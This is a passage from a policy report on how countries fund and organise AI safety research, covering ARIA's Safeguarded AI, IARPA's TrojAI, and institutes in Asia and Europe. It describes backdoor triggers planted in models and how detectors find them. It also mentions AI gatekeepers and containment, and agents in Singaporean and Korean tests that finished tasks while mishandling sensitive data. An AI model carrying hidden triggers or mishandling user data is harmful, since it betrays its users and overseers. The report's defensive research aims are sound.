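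The NSF already had reviewers, standard agreements with universities and regular calls for computer science proposals. Researchers whose special programme ends can still apply to the regular calls, although they compete there with researchers from all of computer science. A new institute such as UK AISI can offer expert sponsors and quicker decisions, but it has to build its own grant system or use that of a funder like UKRI, as UK AISI did for the Systemic Safety Grants.

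## When is a programme run by one director with fixed technical goals the better choice?

A grant scheme lets researchers choose their own problems, so UK AISI's 60 alignment grants went to largely separate projects. A directed programme starts from a single technical goal and pays several teams to build the parts. DARPA has long worked this way, and Britain created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 as its own version.

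### What the director decides

The agency hires a scientist or engineer for a few years and gives them a budget. ARIA's directors normally serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to its *Term-limited by design* (2026). A new director writes a thesis, a public document that explains the goal and why it might be within reach. ARIA also requires that the result be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". The director then splits the work into technical areas, each with its own call for proposals and its own contracts.

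The contracts include dates on which funding can stop. For one group of software projects, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists total funding of £14.2 million, a length of 27 or 30 months, and a "go/no-go" decision after the first 12 months. Between such dates, the director can also ask a team to work on something else.

Peer review spreads the decision among many people, as it did for UK AISI's Systemic Safety Grants. Experts also read proposals to ARIA, but the director recommends which ones to fund and has to justify the choice inside the agency. An odd proposal that one reviewer loves and three dislike will usually get a poor average score, but a director who sees its merit can still recommend it. A director can also exclude a good approach by mistake.

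One person can also decide faster. For a call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA planned to tell applicants the result by 31 July and start the projects on 1 September. A first application to the NIH usually takes much longer.

Panel members are unlikely to face consequences when a project they picked fails. A director is more accountable, because the programme's thesis carries their name. The short appointment weakens this accountability, because the director may leave before anyone can tell whether the idea worked.

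### The plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years developing the idea behind it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) objected that testing an AI system covers only the situations the testers try. If 1,000 random prompts produce no dangerous answer, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.3%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way, and users may write very different ones.

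Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition. He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits. If an AI system controlled an electricity grid, for example, people, with help from AI, would write a mathematical model of the grid and define the harm to avoid, such as a blackout. The controller would need a proof that the probability of a blackout in that model stays below a set limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

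One kind of proof uses a function, B, that assigns a number to every possible state of the grid. B is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any blackout. From any state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching a blackout is then at most B's starting value, so if B starts at 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand. Such a function is very hard to find for a large grid but much easier to check. The guarantee applies only to the model of the grid, and a real grid can fail in ways the model leaves out.

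The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple thought countries might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. For that, the research would have to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI in less than 15 years, and the safeguarded systems would have to deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime. In his simplified game-theory model, each country would do best under those conditions by cooperating as long as the others did.

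He divided the work into three technical areas:

| Original area | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Create a language for models and proofs, and software to store and check them | ARIA renamed it Tooling and moved £18 million into it |
| Machine learning | Train AI to write the models and proofs, and to control systems in ways people can verify | ARIA cancelled its £18 million award in 2025 |
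| Applications | Use the results in areas such as energy and supply chains | ARIA shifted its main focus to cybersecurity in 2026 |

The first call, for mathematical theory, offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, and Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* put the expected number of awards at 10 to 16. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects. Their leaders include professors and independent researchers, a few of them in Italy and Estonia. ARIA wanted the groups to work together on a single, dissertation-length definition of the language. An ordinary grant scheme would have had little power to make 22 groups of mathematicians agree on one definition.

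### Why ARIA changed the plan

ARIA intended to give the whole £18 million for machine learning to one British non-profit. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ruled out universities and for-profit companies as hosts because ARIA doubted they could meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants had to submit a proposal of 30 to 50 pages and raise at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA (2025) had already set aside £1 million for up to five teams to prepare proposals.

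ARIA then stopped the competition close to its deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed during a call.

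This was a sensible use of additionality, and few grant committees could have acted on it so quickly. ARIA still lost some of the £1 million's value, and applicants who received none of the money had worked for nothing. The decision also fits some parts of the area better than others. In a benchmark that ARIA later cited, general-purpose models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, but only 27% in another. Those results concern software, and they give less reason to expect that companies will also train AI controllers with verifiable behaviour for power grids.

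ARIA next changed the applications area. Nine British teams had started work in it in 2025, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA had planned a second phase, in which it would choose two to four subjects in July 2026 and pay for full products, but it dropped this phase in early 2026. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few.

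ARIA's reason was that powerful AI with dangerous uses had become openly available, which the original plan had assumed might not happen. A gatekeeper restrains only people who choose to use one, so if attackers can get a capable model without it, protecting the systems they might attack becomes more urgent.

By April 2026 Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser and handed its leadership to Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led a DARPA programme on provably secure software. In May Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to harm.

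It is now unclear who should get the blame if Safeguarded AI disappoints, because Dalrymple chose the mathematics, Ammann chose the present goals, and the agency's leaders approved both. The new version may well be more useful, but its aim is different. ARIA originally set out to prove things about how AI systems behave. Most of the new money for applications pays for proofs about ordinary software that attackers might use AI to break into, though at least one of the new projects concerns the containment of AI agents.

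### Eight weeks to build and attack

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. HACMS, Fisher's old programme at DARPA, used it to protect vehicles including a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The method has remained rare because it takes so much labour. Specialists spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, or about one and a half lines per person per working day. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work.

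ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity projects, offered £20 million and set out eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying software. An independent red team, which has watched the work throughout, then has a week to break it. In the last week the builders study the red team's report and agree a new target with ARIA. If AI models improve, a target that was too ambitious in September may be feasible by March, and this schedule lets ARIA raise its demands without a new competition.

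ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles that could total £1.4 million, nearly half of a typical £3 million project. ARIA had planned to fund three to six teams of builders, but its *Safeguarded AI* overview page now lists eight projects worth £22 million. If all eight follow the same calendar, the red team will have more systems to attack in its one week than ARIA planned for.

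The red team is necessary because a proof can be correct while the specification omits something important. A verified login system might admit only people with a valid password and still let in a thief who has stolen one. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks, which exclude phishing and compromised suppliers, account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most of that cost in place.

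ARIA opened another call for its *Safeguarded AI* programme in September 2026, with a first cut-off of 31 October. On the programme's funding page, ARIA promises decisions by 30 November. The programme finishes at the end of 2027, so a team selected on 30 November will have at most 13 months for its work.

### Hidden triggers in AI models

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, has finished a directed programme on AI safety. Resilience Media (2026) reports that IARPA announced the programme, TrojAI, in 2019. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally until it receives a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. IARPA wanted software that could detect Trojans before anyone deployed a model.

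The organisers trained large numbers of models and planted Trojans in some of them. One round of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, for example, had 360 models that answered questions about a text, and half contained a Trojan. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. The organisers ran these on models the teams had never seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A separate test team then studied when each method worked.

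Detectors were scored by cross-entropy loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, so teams gained nothing by overstating their certainty. A detector estimates the probability, p, that a model contains a Trojan. The penalty is −ln(p) if the model contains one and −ln(1−p) if it doesn't. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. One that answers 1% for a model with a Trojan gets a penalty of 4.6 for that model.

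Two main methods emerged. The first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal numbers, and the second works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. Finding such an input doesn't prove that an attacker tampered with the model, because researchers also found "natural" Trojans, which are weaknesses in clean models that act like planted triggers.

TrojAI established which methods worked under known conditions and which problems remained, and it gave researchers a common way to compare their results. It did not produce a detector that works on every model, and NIST, which hosted the leaderboard, warned that a score applied only to the set of models in that test. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* reports that the programme also opened the data and the leaderboard to outsiders, so a group without a contract could still test its ideas.

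### Bets that suit one director

TrojAI and the new version of Safeguarded AI both have checkable goals. The organisers of TrojAI knew which models they had poisoned, and a red team either breaks into a program or doesn't. A director can use such results to decide which team to stop. A goal such as "make AI honest" is as poorly suited to a programme run by a director as it is to a prize. Without an agreed test, the director would have to rely on personal opinion, and teams would learn to please them.

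The choice also depends on how much money an idea needs before it can succeed. Suppose there are ten promising approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. If a tenth of the budget is enough for a fair trial, funding all ten gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% for putting everything into one. But if each approach needs the whole budget, ten small grants will probably achieve nothing. Safeguarded AI is closer to needing the whole budget, because its theory, software and applications are of limited use without one another, while alignment research as a whole is closer to the case where small grants are enough. A funder can support both a concentrated programme and a spread of grants, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists ARIA among the backers of UK AISI's grants.

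Concentrating power in a few people risks bad or unexplained choices. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers criticised awards across ARIA's programmes. One American company received nearly £9 million to develop energy-efficient AI, but the reporters could not establish whether it was still trading. A venture capital firm got £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers a day after it set up a British subsidiary. Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary science committee, questioned how such awards benefited Britain.

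ARIA answered that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams and that its contracts with foreign organisations benefit the country. A new subsidiary is not evidence of bad research, and an agency that funds risky ideas should expect some companies to fail. But the public can't tell a reasonable risk from a careless one unless the agency explains why it made the award. ARIA could publish a page of reasons for each large award without slowing its directors. It could also ask an outside scientist who doubts the thesis to review the programme at each go/no-go date, while leaving the decision to the director.

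### Keeping the tools and the people

A directed programme closes even when it succeeds. ARIA expects its directors to return to their fields, and it does not employ the teams it funds. Closing programmes keeps the agency from supporting stale ideas, but nobody automatically stays to fix the software.

Under the 2025 plan for Safeguarded AI, the non-profit that won the machine-learning award would take over the software teams' code in August or September 2027 and maintain it. When ARIA cancelled the award, it also lost the planned maintainer. Ammann's thesis lists the upkeep of the tools after 2027 as an open question.

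The code for the tools will at least be available, since it is open-source or permissively licensed by default. Cybersecurity teams can keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release it. This stops teams from leaving a useful product unused, but it can't help if the team has dissolved and nobody else understands the code.

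TrojAI had a more durable partner in NIST, a permanent agency that was involved from early on. NIST has published "leftovers" from its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, which are models that the organisers trained but never used, and warns that they are not of high quality. Researchers can still use them to test detectors now that IARPA's contracts have ended. But hosting data is much easier than maintaining a complicated set of tools.

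ARIA could pay for that maintenance out of the existing budget. Two engineers at £120,000 a year each would cost £1.2 million over five years, about 2% of the programme's £59 million. They would need a permanent employer, such as a university or UK AISI, and should start before the original developers leave. DARPA likewise set aside money for adoption after its AI Cyber Challenge.

ARIA needs to decide about the researchers earlier than about the software. If most contracts run out at the end of 2027, many teams will be looking for work in the same few months, and the best engineers will probably leave first. ARIA could decide by mid-2027 which teams to extend, and tell the rest early enough for them to apply elsewhere.

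## How have countries organised the work through universities?

ARIA's researchers will need new employers when its contracts end, and universities are the obvious choice for many. Singapore, India and Canada have put AI safety research in universities from the start. A university already has laboratories, students and a payroll, so research can begin before the government has built its own organisation. The three countries differ widely in how much say they give researchers over what to study.

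### Singapore's institute at a university

Singapore gave the title of AI Safety Institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University instead of creating a new legal body. The centre had opened in November 2022 to study "trust tech", including ways for businesses to share data safely. According to the institute's *About Us* page, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, develops the basic policy and deals with other countries' institutes, while the centre does the technical work.

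IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a public funder, gave the Digital Trust Centre S$50 million (about US$39 million) for five years from October 2022, according to its *About Us* page. That is S$10 million a year, but AI safety gets only part of it. The same money pays for research grants, engineering help for companies and the training of 100 specialists in digital trust.

The institute specialises in testing AI in languages other than English, which American and British developers have less reason to do. In 2026 it published the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, for which participants from 14 countries tested whether AI applications would leak data when used in English and in regional languages. They found that the applications behaved inconsistently and had inadequate protection across languages. The institute also published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus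 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that year, which came out of an international scientific meeting and lists the research problems that most need work.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute also worked with South Korea's to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The institutes gave the agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. The Singapore institute reports that an agent could complete its task and still mishandle sensitive data, which a test that checked only for task completion would have missed.

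IMDA helps turn such research into tools companies can use. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes a starter kit that IMDA announced in October 2026. The kit shows companies how to check which data an agent used, what it decided and whether it stayed within its permissions. The safety institute advised on the kit alongside more than 20 companies, so it is unclear how much of it came from the institute's research.

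The centre's five years of funding run out in autumn 2027. The Straits Times' *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in October 2026 that Singapore would continue to invest in the institute's abilities, but it gives no amount. The staff need to know well before the grant ends whether funding will continue, because the NIH evidence suggests that the centre would lose some of its junior researchers after even a short gap.

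One possible source of funding is Singapore's larger plan for public AI research. The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* reports that the government will set up research centres in public institutions between 2025 and 2030, with "responsible AI" as one of four priorities. If responsible AI got a tenth of the S$1 billion, it would receive twice the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant. The plan also expands doctoral fellowships and brings in visiting professors, eight of them by January 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026).

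Singapore gave the title to an existing centre, which was quick and cheap and meant the institute had staff from its first day. The risk is that a centre carries on as before under a new name, but the agent tests are reasonable evidence that this one changed at least part of its work.

### India's hub and its 13 projects

India chose a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office sets priorities while universities and other organisations do the research. The IndiaAI Safety Institute is meant to be the hub. According to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the institute will start inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and its partners will take on projects under the mission's "Safe and Trusted" heading. The mission chooses the themes and invites proposals.

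The projects started before the hub was ready. IndiaAI described the institute as already established in a call for partners, but ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reported in July 2026 that India was still setting it up. That October, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said there were 13 projects and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Until the hub is working, India has something closer to a small grant scheme. Each team can do good research, but no permanent staff can combine the results or test new models on release.

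The first call produced eight projects. Their themes include reducing bias, protecting privacy, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning", which means making a model forget something it learned in training (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The second call opened in December 2024. It drew more than 400 proposals, and a committee of outside experts and officials helped choose five (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

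About one in 80 applications to the Indian mission succeeded, compared with about one in 13 for UK AISI's Alignment Project. If each Indian proposal took three working days to write, applicants spent about five and a half researcher-years competing for five grants. Such a low success rate makes poor use of researchers' time, and the mission could have avoided it by asking for a one-page outline first or funding more projects.

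The mission could afford more. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) gives the five-year budget for Safe and Trusted AI as Rs 20.46 crore (about 205 million rupees, or a little over $2 million), which is 0.2% of the mission's budget. Divided among 13 projects, it comes to less than $200,000 each, with nothing left for the hub.

The mission has also set aside Rs 883 crore for training people in AI, 43 times as much as for safety. ANI reports that the mission had awarded 686 fellowships by July 2026. Reserving 3% of the training budget for students who work on AI safety would more than double India's planned spending on it without new money.

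Even approved money can be slow to arrive. The whole IndiaAI Mission spent only Rs 19.25 crore in the financial year that ended in March 2025, and the government later cut the following year's budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore. India also has three university-led AI centres for agriculture, health and cities. By August 2026, two-thirds of the way through their five-year funding period, they had received 23.5% of their money, according to Mukherjee's *Centre releases less than a fourth of AI CoE funds*. These centres don't study AI safety, but their delays show the risk to any university that hires staff before announced funding arrives.

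Results are harder to find than awards. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, told the conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark" (a standard set of tests). That may be too sweeping, depending on which tests count as safety benchmarks. A benchmark in Indian languages would be a sensible first project for the hub, because every team could use it and foreign developers are unlikely to build a good one.

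### Canada's programme at CIFAR

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and divided the research in two. The National Research Council, a federal agency, handles projects the government requests. Researchers propose the other projects through CIFAR, a research organisation that supports scientists at universities across the country. The government gave CIFAR C$27 million for this. CIFAR had helped run the national AI strategy since 2017, so it already knew most of the people who might apply.

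The programme's co-directors shape its agenda. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports them saying that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possible threat to humanity's survival from AI far more intelligent than people. They also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects. Within these limits, the researchers choose their own questions.

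CIFAR's first ten awards were one-year "Catalyst Grants" of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdocs (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A team with two postdocs would have at most C$50,000 for each, before paying for computing. A professor can start quickly with such a grant, but the postdocs would have to look for their next jobs within months.

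*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects by the end of its first year. If those 12 include the ten small grants, the other two projects received an average of C$700,000 each. CIFAR therefore seems to have funded many small trials and a few larger projects.

In February 2026 CIFAR committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects in UK AISI's Alignment Project, each of which gets up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Alignment research is relevant to the loss of human control, so this moved the programme somewhat beyond its original focus on nearer risks. Joining another country's competition also saves a small funder from building its own. But it leaves researchers dependent on foreign decisions. UK AISI decided not to hold a round in summer 2026, so Canadians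 who had hoped to apply then could not.

A month later CIFAR awarded over C$1 million more for research on how AI safety problems arise in society, according to a list of related news beside its *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). These awards total about C$4.4 million in the 16 months after the institute's launch, or 16% of the C$27 million. At that rate the money would last about eight years. The real rate of spending is probably higher, because this leaves out CIFAR's running costs and anything it has awarded since March. But a programme with money left could at least offer its best one-year grantees a second year.

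Canada has spent far more on its general programme of AI chairs, which helps universities and AI institutes pay professors and run their laboratories. The Logic (2026) reported in May, while researchers were waiting for a new national AI strategy, that CIFAR had allocated the last C$24 million of the programme's C$162.2 million, bringing the number of chairs to 143. The chairs could matter more for AI safety than the small grants, because a professor who takes an interest in the subject can supervise students in it for decades.

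### Norway's five-year centres

Norway makes fewer, larger awards. The Research Council of Norway's *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)* invited bids for four to six centres, each to receive 75 to 200 million kroner (roughly $7.5 million to $20 million) over five years from 2025. The council set the broad subjects (AI, digital security and the effects of digital technology on society), and universities and research institutes proposed their own programmes.

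DHIS2, a health-information project at the University of Oslo, reports that 50 applied. The University of Bergen's *Four UiB candidates shortlisted in the AI centre competition* reports that the council cut them to 19 and interviewed the finalists. It then chose six. About one in eight applicants therefore succeeded, ten times the rate in India's second call, and the winners got enough money to hire people for several years.

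Only some of the six centres deal mainly with AI safety. They are also meant to develop AI technology and strengthen innovation in business, according to the Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*. TRUST, which studies trustworthy AI, and SURE-AI ("Sustainable, Risk-averse and Ethical AI") are the closest to AI safety. Simula, a research laboratory, hosts SURE-AI and takes part in two of the other centres. Even if the six centres shared the full billion kroner, together they would spend about 200 million a year. Norway already had over 600 AI research projects that planned to spend about a billion kroner in 2025, according to the Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative*.

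TRUST brings together the University of Oslo, the Norwegian Computing Center, the research institute SINTEF and 77 other partners, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI*. If TRUST received the maximum grant and split it equally, each partner would get 500,000 kroner (about $50,000) a year. In practice, a company or ministry may join to try out results and take no money. A centre this broad has many possible users for its research, but its leaders have to keep the programme from splitting into 80 small, separate projects.

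The centres are only about a year into their work, so it is too early to judge their findings. Their main advantage over a one-year grant is that a doctoral student can start and finish within one funding period if the centre recruits promptly.

### Europe's networks of excellence

The European Union instead funds "networks of excellence" that connect existing laboratories, usually with enough money for shared projects and visits but not for a large permanent staff. TAILOR, which Linköping University in Sweden has led since 2020, works on trustworthy AI. It began with more than 50 partners and about €12 million for three years, or roughly €80,000 a year for each partner. ELSA, which the German research centre CISPA has led since 2022, focuses on secure and safe AI, including ways to certify that a system can resist attacks.

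A network can help a researcher in a small country find collaborators and use expertise that their own university lacks. It is a weak way to create a new field, because €80,000 pays for about one junior researcher. It works best where universities already have professors and students in the subject, paid by other funders.

### The wait for the first graduates

Britain has tried to train new specialists directly. UKRI, the public research funder, pays for the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London runs with Imperial College London. UKRI called for proposals for AI doctoral centres in 2018 and announced the winners in February 2019. The first students arrived that autumn with four years of funding, so they could be expected to finish in autumn 2023 at the earliest, about five years after the call. Many doctoral students take longer than their funding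 lasts.

UKRI was fairly quick, since students arrived within about a year of the call. Most of the wait for graduates is the doctorate itself. A government that opened a similar call in early 2027 should expect its first graduates in about 2032. That may be too late if it expects very capable AI within a few years.

The field can also change while students are training. The London centre specialises in methods that use explicit models and logical rules to make AI systems safe. Its first students began three years before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made large language models the field's main concern. Their training is still useful because programmes such as Safeguarded AI need people who understand formal proofs. But a government planning a doctoral centre in 2018 could not have known which skills it would want in 2023.

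These figures make doctoral training look slower than it is, because by the second or third year a good student may already be publishing results or building tests that others can use. Doctorates are also cheap. UKRI put £100 million into 16 AI doctoral centres for about 1,000 students, or about £100,000 per student, which is less than a senior researcher at UK AISI can earn in a year.

The number of supervisors also limits how many researchers a country can train. If a professor can supervise six doctoral students at a time and each takes four years, the professor produces an average of 1.5 graduates a year. A country with ten AI safety professors can then train about 15 new researchers a year, however many scholarships it offers. Canada's chairs address this limit by funding professors. If a government starts with scholarships, its students may have to work under people who know little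 about the subject.

A government that wants researchers within a year or two has to recruit them from other fields. It can pay postdocs in computer security, statistics or mathematics to spend a year on an AI safety problem, as Canada's Catalyst Grants could do. It can also offer an extra year of funding to doctoral students who are halfway through a degree and want to change topic. The best plan is probably to start both recruiting from other fields and a doctoral programme now, because the people who change fields can later supervise the new students.

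### Pay, papers and tools

Universities usually pay much less than AI companies and, unlike UK AISI, rarely offer a special allowance that closes part of the gap. They can give researchers students to work with, freedom to choose a topic and, for some, a permanent post. That is enough for many theorists but less attractive to engineers, who seldom get permanent academic jobs and may need far more computing power than a university can provide.

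Universities also judge people largely by their papers. A researcher who invents a new way to test an AI model can publish it and move on, while someone who spends two years maintaining the testing software may have nothing to show a promotion committee. But governments and companies need the software to keep working after the paper comes out. A funder can address this by paying for engineers whose main job, by contract, is maintenance. Singapore's centre employs engineers to support its researchers, and its partner IMDA has a reason to care whether businesses can use the results.

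Universities are poorly suited to secret work, such as testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. They depend on open discussion and often on foreign students, who may be unable to get security clearance.

### New names for old work

When a government offers money for AI safety, researchers have a reason to describe their existing work as AI safety. "Trust", "responsibility" and "ethics" are broad enough to make this easy. DHIS2 says that the director of its centre is a principal investigator in TRUST, and that one of its existing partners, Rwanda's health ministry, is also part of the project. The project could lead to valuable research on whether AI is reliable in clinics, or it could mostly continue Oslo's existing work on health data, and the list of partners doesn't show which.

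Relabelling existing research is sometimes worthwhile. An expert in software testing who applies the same methods to AI agents may achieve more than a newcomer to both subjects, and Singapore benefited from having a centre it could redirect. Public money is wasted when the new description changes nothing about the research. A funder can reduce this risk by asking applicants what they will stop doing if they win, and by comparing the proposal with their earlier papers.

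### How hard a university programme is to close

A minister can reorganise a government institute by moving its staff to another department, as Britain did with UK AISI. A university programme is harder to end quickly because the university employs the staff, the government has usually signed a grant agreement for several years, and students have been promised enough time to finish. Professors with permanent posts remain when the grant ends and can look for money elsewhere.

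This protects professors the most, since postdocs and engineers often have contracts that end with the grant. A university host also does not help much if the government approves money and then releases it slowly, as India has done with its AI centres. A university can protect its staff by agreeing in advance to pay their salaries for six months if public money is late, and a government could make this a condition of hosting a centre.

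Norway's six centres all started in 2025 with five years of funding, so in 2030 they will face the same problem as ARIA's teams, whose contracts mostly end together. The research council could still avoid this by reviewing three of the centres in 2028 and the other three in 2029, and telling each one the result at least a year before its money ends.

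## How have countries organised the work through existing public agencies?

A minister can usually give a public agency a new task, whereas universities mostly decide for themselves what to study. Japan, South Korea, France, Australia and the European Union have all given AI safety work to existing public bodies. China spreads the work across state laboratories and universities, and an association represents them abroad.

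### Japan's institute in an IT agency

Japan had an AI safety institute by February 2024, two months after Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, asked for one. It moved this quickly by putting the institute's office inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body with its own staff, payroll and building. *令和8年度計画*, IPA's plan for the 2026 fiscal year, lists the agency's main duties as digital infrastructure, digital skills and cybersecurity.

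IPA shares control of the institute with other public bodies. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies that take part, from the police to the agriculture ministry, along with IPA and four national research organisations. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a committee that reviews its projects. She is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

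This structure gives the Japan AI Safety Institute contacts across government but also slows its work. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members have different rules for handling information. The institute admits that its layers of governance make it hard to act quickly, and that limits on civil-service pay make it hard to recruit.

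By March 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. Their main products were guides for companies on how to evaluate an AI system, attack it to find weaknesses, check the quality of its data and respond when it causes an accident. The institute also released free software, with test data, to help companies apply the evaluation guide. More than 30 organisations joined its working groups on robotics, health care, data quality and certification. This work could help a hospital that is buying an AI system and doesn't know what to check, but it involves little new research.

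*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the country's AI Safety Institute, concluded that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or test models itself. The national laboratories had the expertise, but the institute wasn't directing them. The institute had given other countries a dataset that one of the laboratories made, and had published a testing tool that it paid NEC and other companies to develop. It had not looked for hidden back doors or deliberate malfunctions in AI models. The Cabinet Office wrote that, as a result, the institute produced only guides.

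The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and the figures support this. The institute received ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. That is about ¥12 million for each of its 31 staff, which leaves almost nothing for computing even if other bodies paid some of the salaries.

### Japan's attempt to catch up

In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, like Britain's. The Cabinet Office is planning more cautiously, for 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The institute is supposed to build a testing facility first, then use it to test models for risks, including whether they help people make chemical or biological weapons.

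Japan's government set aside ¥8.8 billion (about $55 million) for this in the next supplementary budget, 23 times the earlier sum. If each employee costs ¥15 million a year, 60 would cost ¥900 million, about a tenth of the money, so recruitment is now a bigger problem than funding. Some of the rest will go to a national laboratory that studies robots working alongside people. The Cabinet Office describes a related programme in which money passes through the economy ministry and IPA to private contractors, who produce guides, tools and test sets. Contracting is quick, but the institute still needs staff who can judge the quality of a contractor's tests.

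Ministries are also lending staff to the institute for one or two years. Of the 13 posts in the draft plan, five are for guidelines, data quality and certification, three for security, three for administration, one for foreign relations and one for surveying how people use AI. The institute is hiring researchers separately, but the loaned staff will mostly strengthen the kind of work it already does.

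The larger sum isn't a permanent budget either. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the ordinary AI budget for fiscal 2026 is ¥502.7 billion, of which ¥1.1 billion, or 0.2%, is for AI governance. The ruling party has asked for a steady operating grant so the institute can employ more people permanently. It also wants specialists to be paid more than civil servants normally are. Finally, it wants the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute, which would require a change in the law.

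Meanwhile, the government has given the institute more work. After a series of data leaks, Takaichi ordered ministries in October 2026 to check their systems for weaknesses faster, with the institute's support. Infobae's *Japón lanzó un plan de emergencia con IA y equipos de élite* (2026) reports that the cabinet followed in November with ¥10 billion of emergency measures, including about ¥2 billion for using AI to check government systems. The work is urgent and suits an institute housed in a cybersecurity agency. But if ten of the institute's technical staff spend six months on it, they can't use that time to build tests of frontier models.

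### South Korea's institute in a research laboratory

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large national laboratory. ETRI already employs engineers and runs experiments, so its existing work is closer to safety research than an IT agency's. The government planned three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

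The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director* links the early staff shortage to the institute's position as an ETRI affiliate. The institute recruits through ETRI's system, so it didn't have to set up its own, but it has less freedom to offer unusual pay or contracts.

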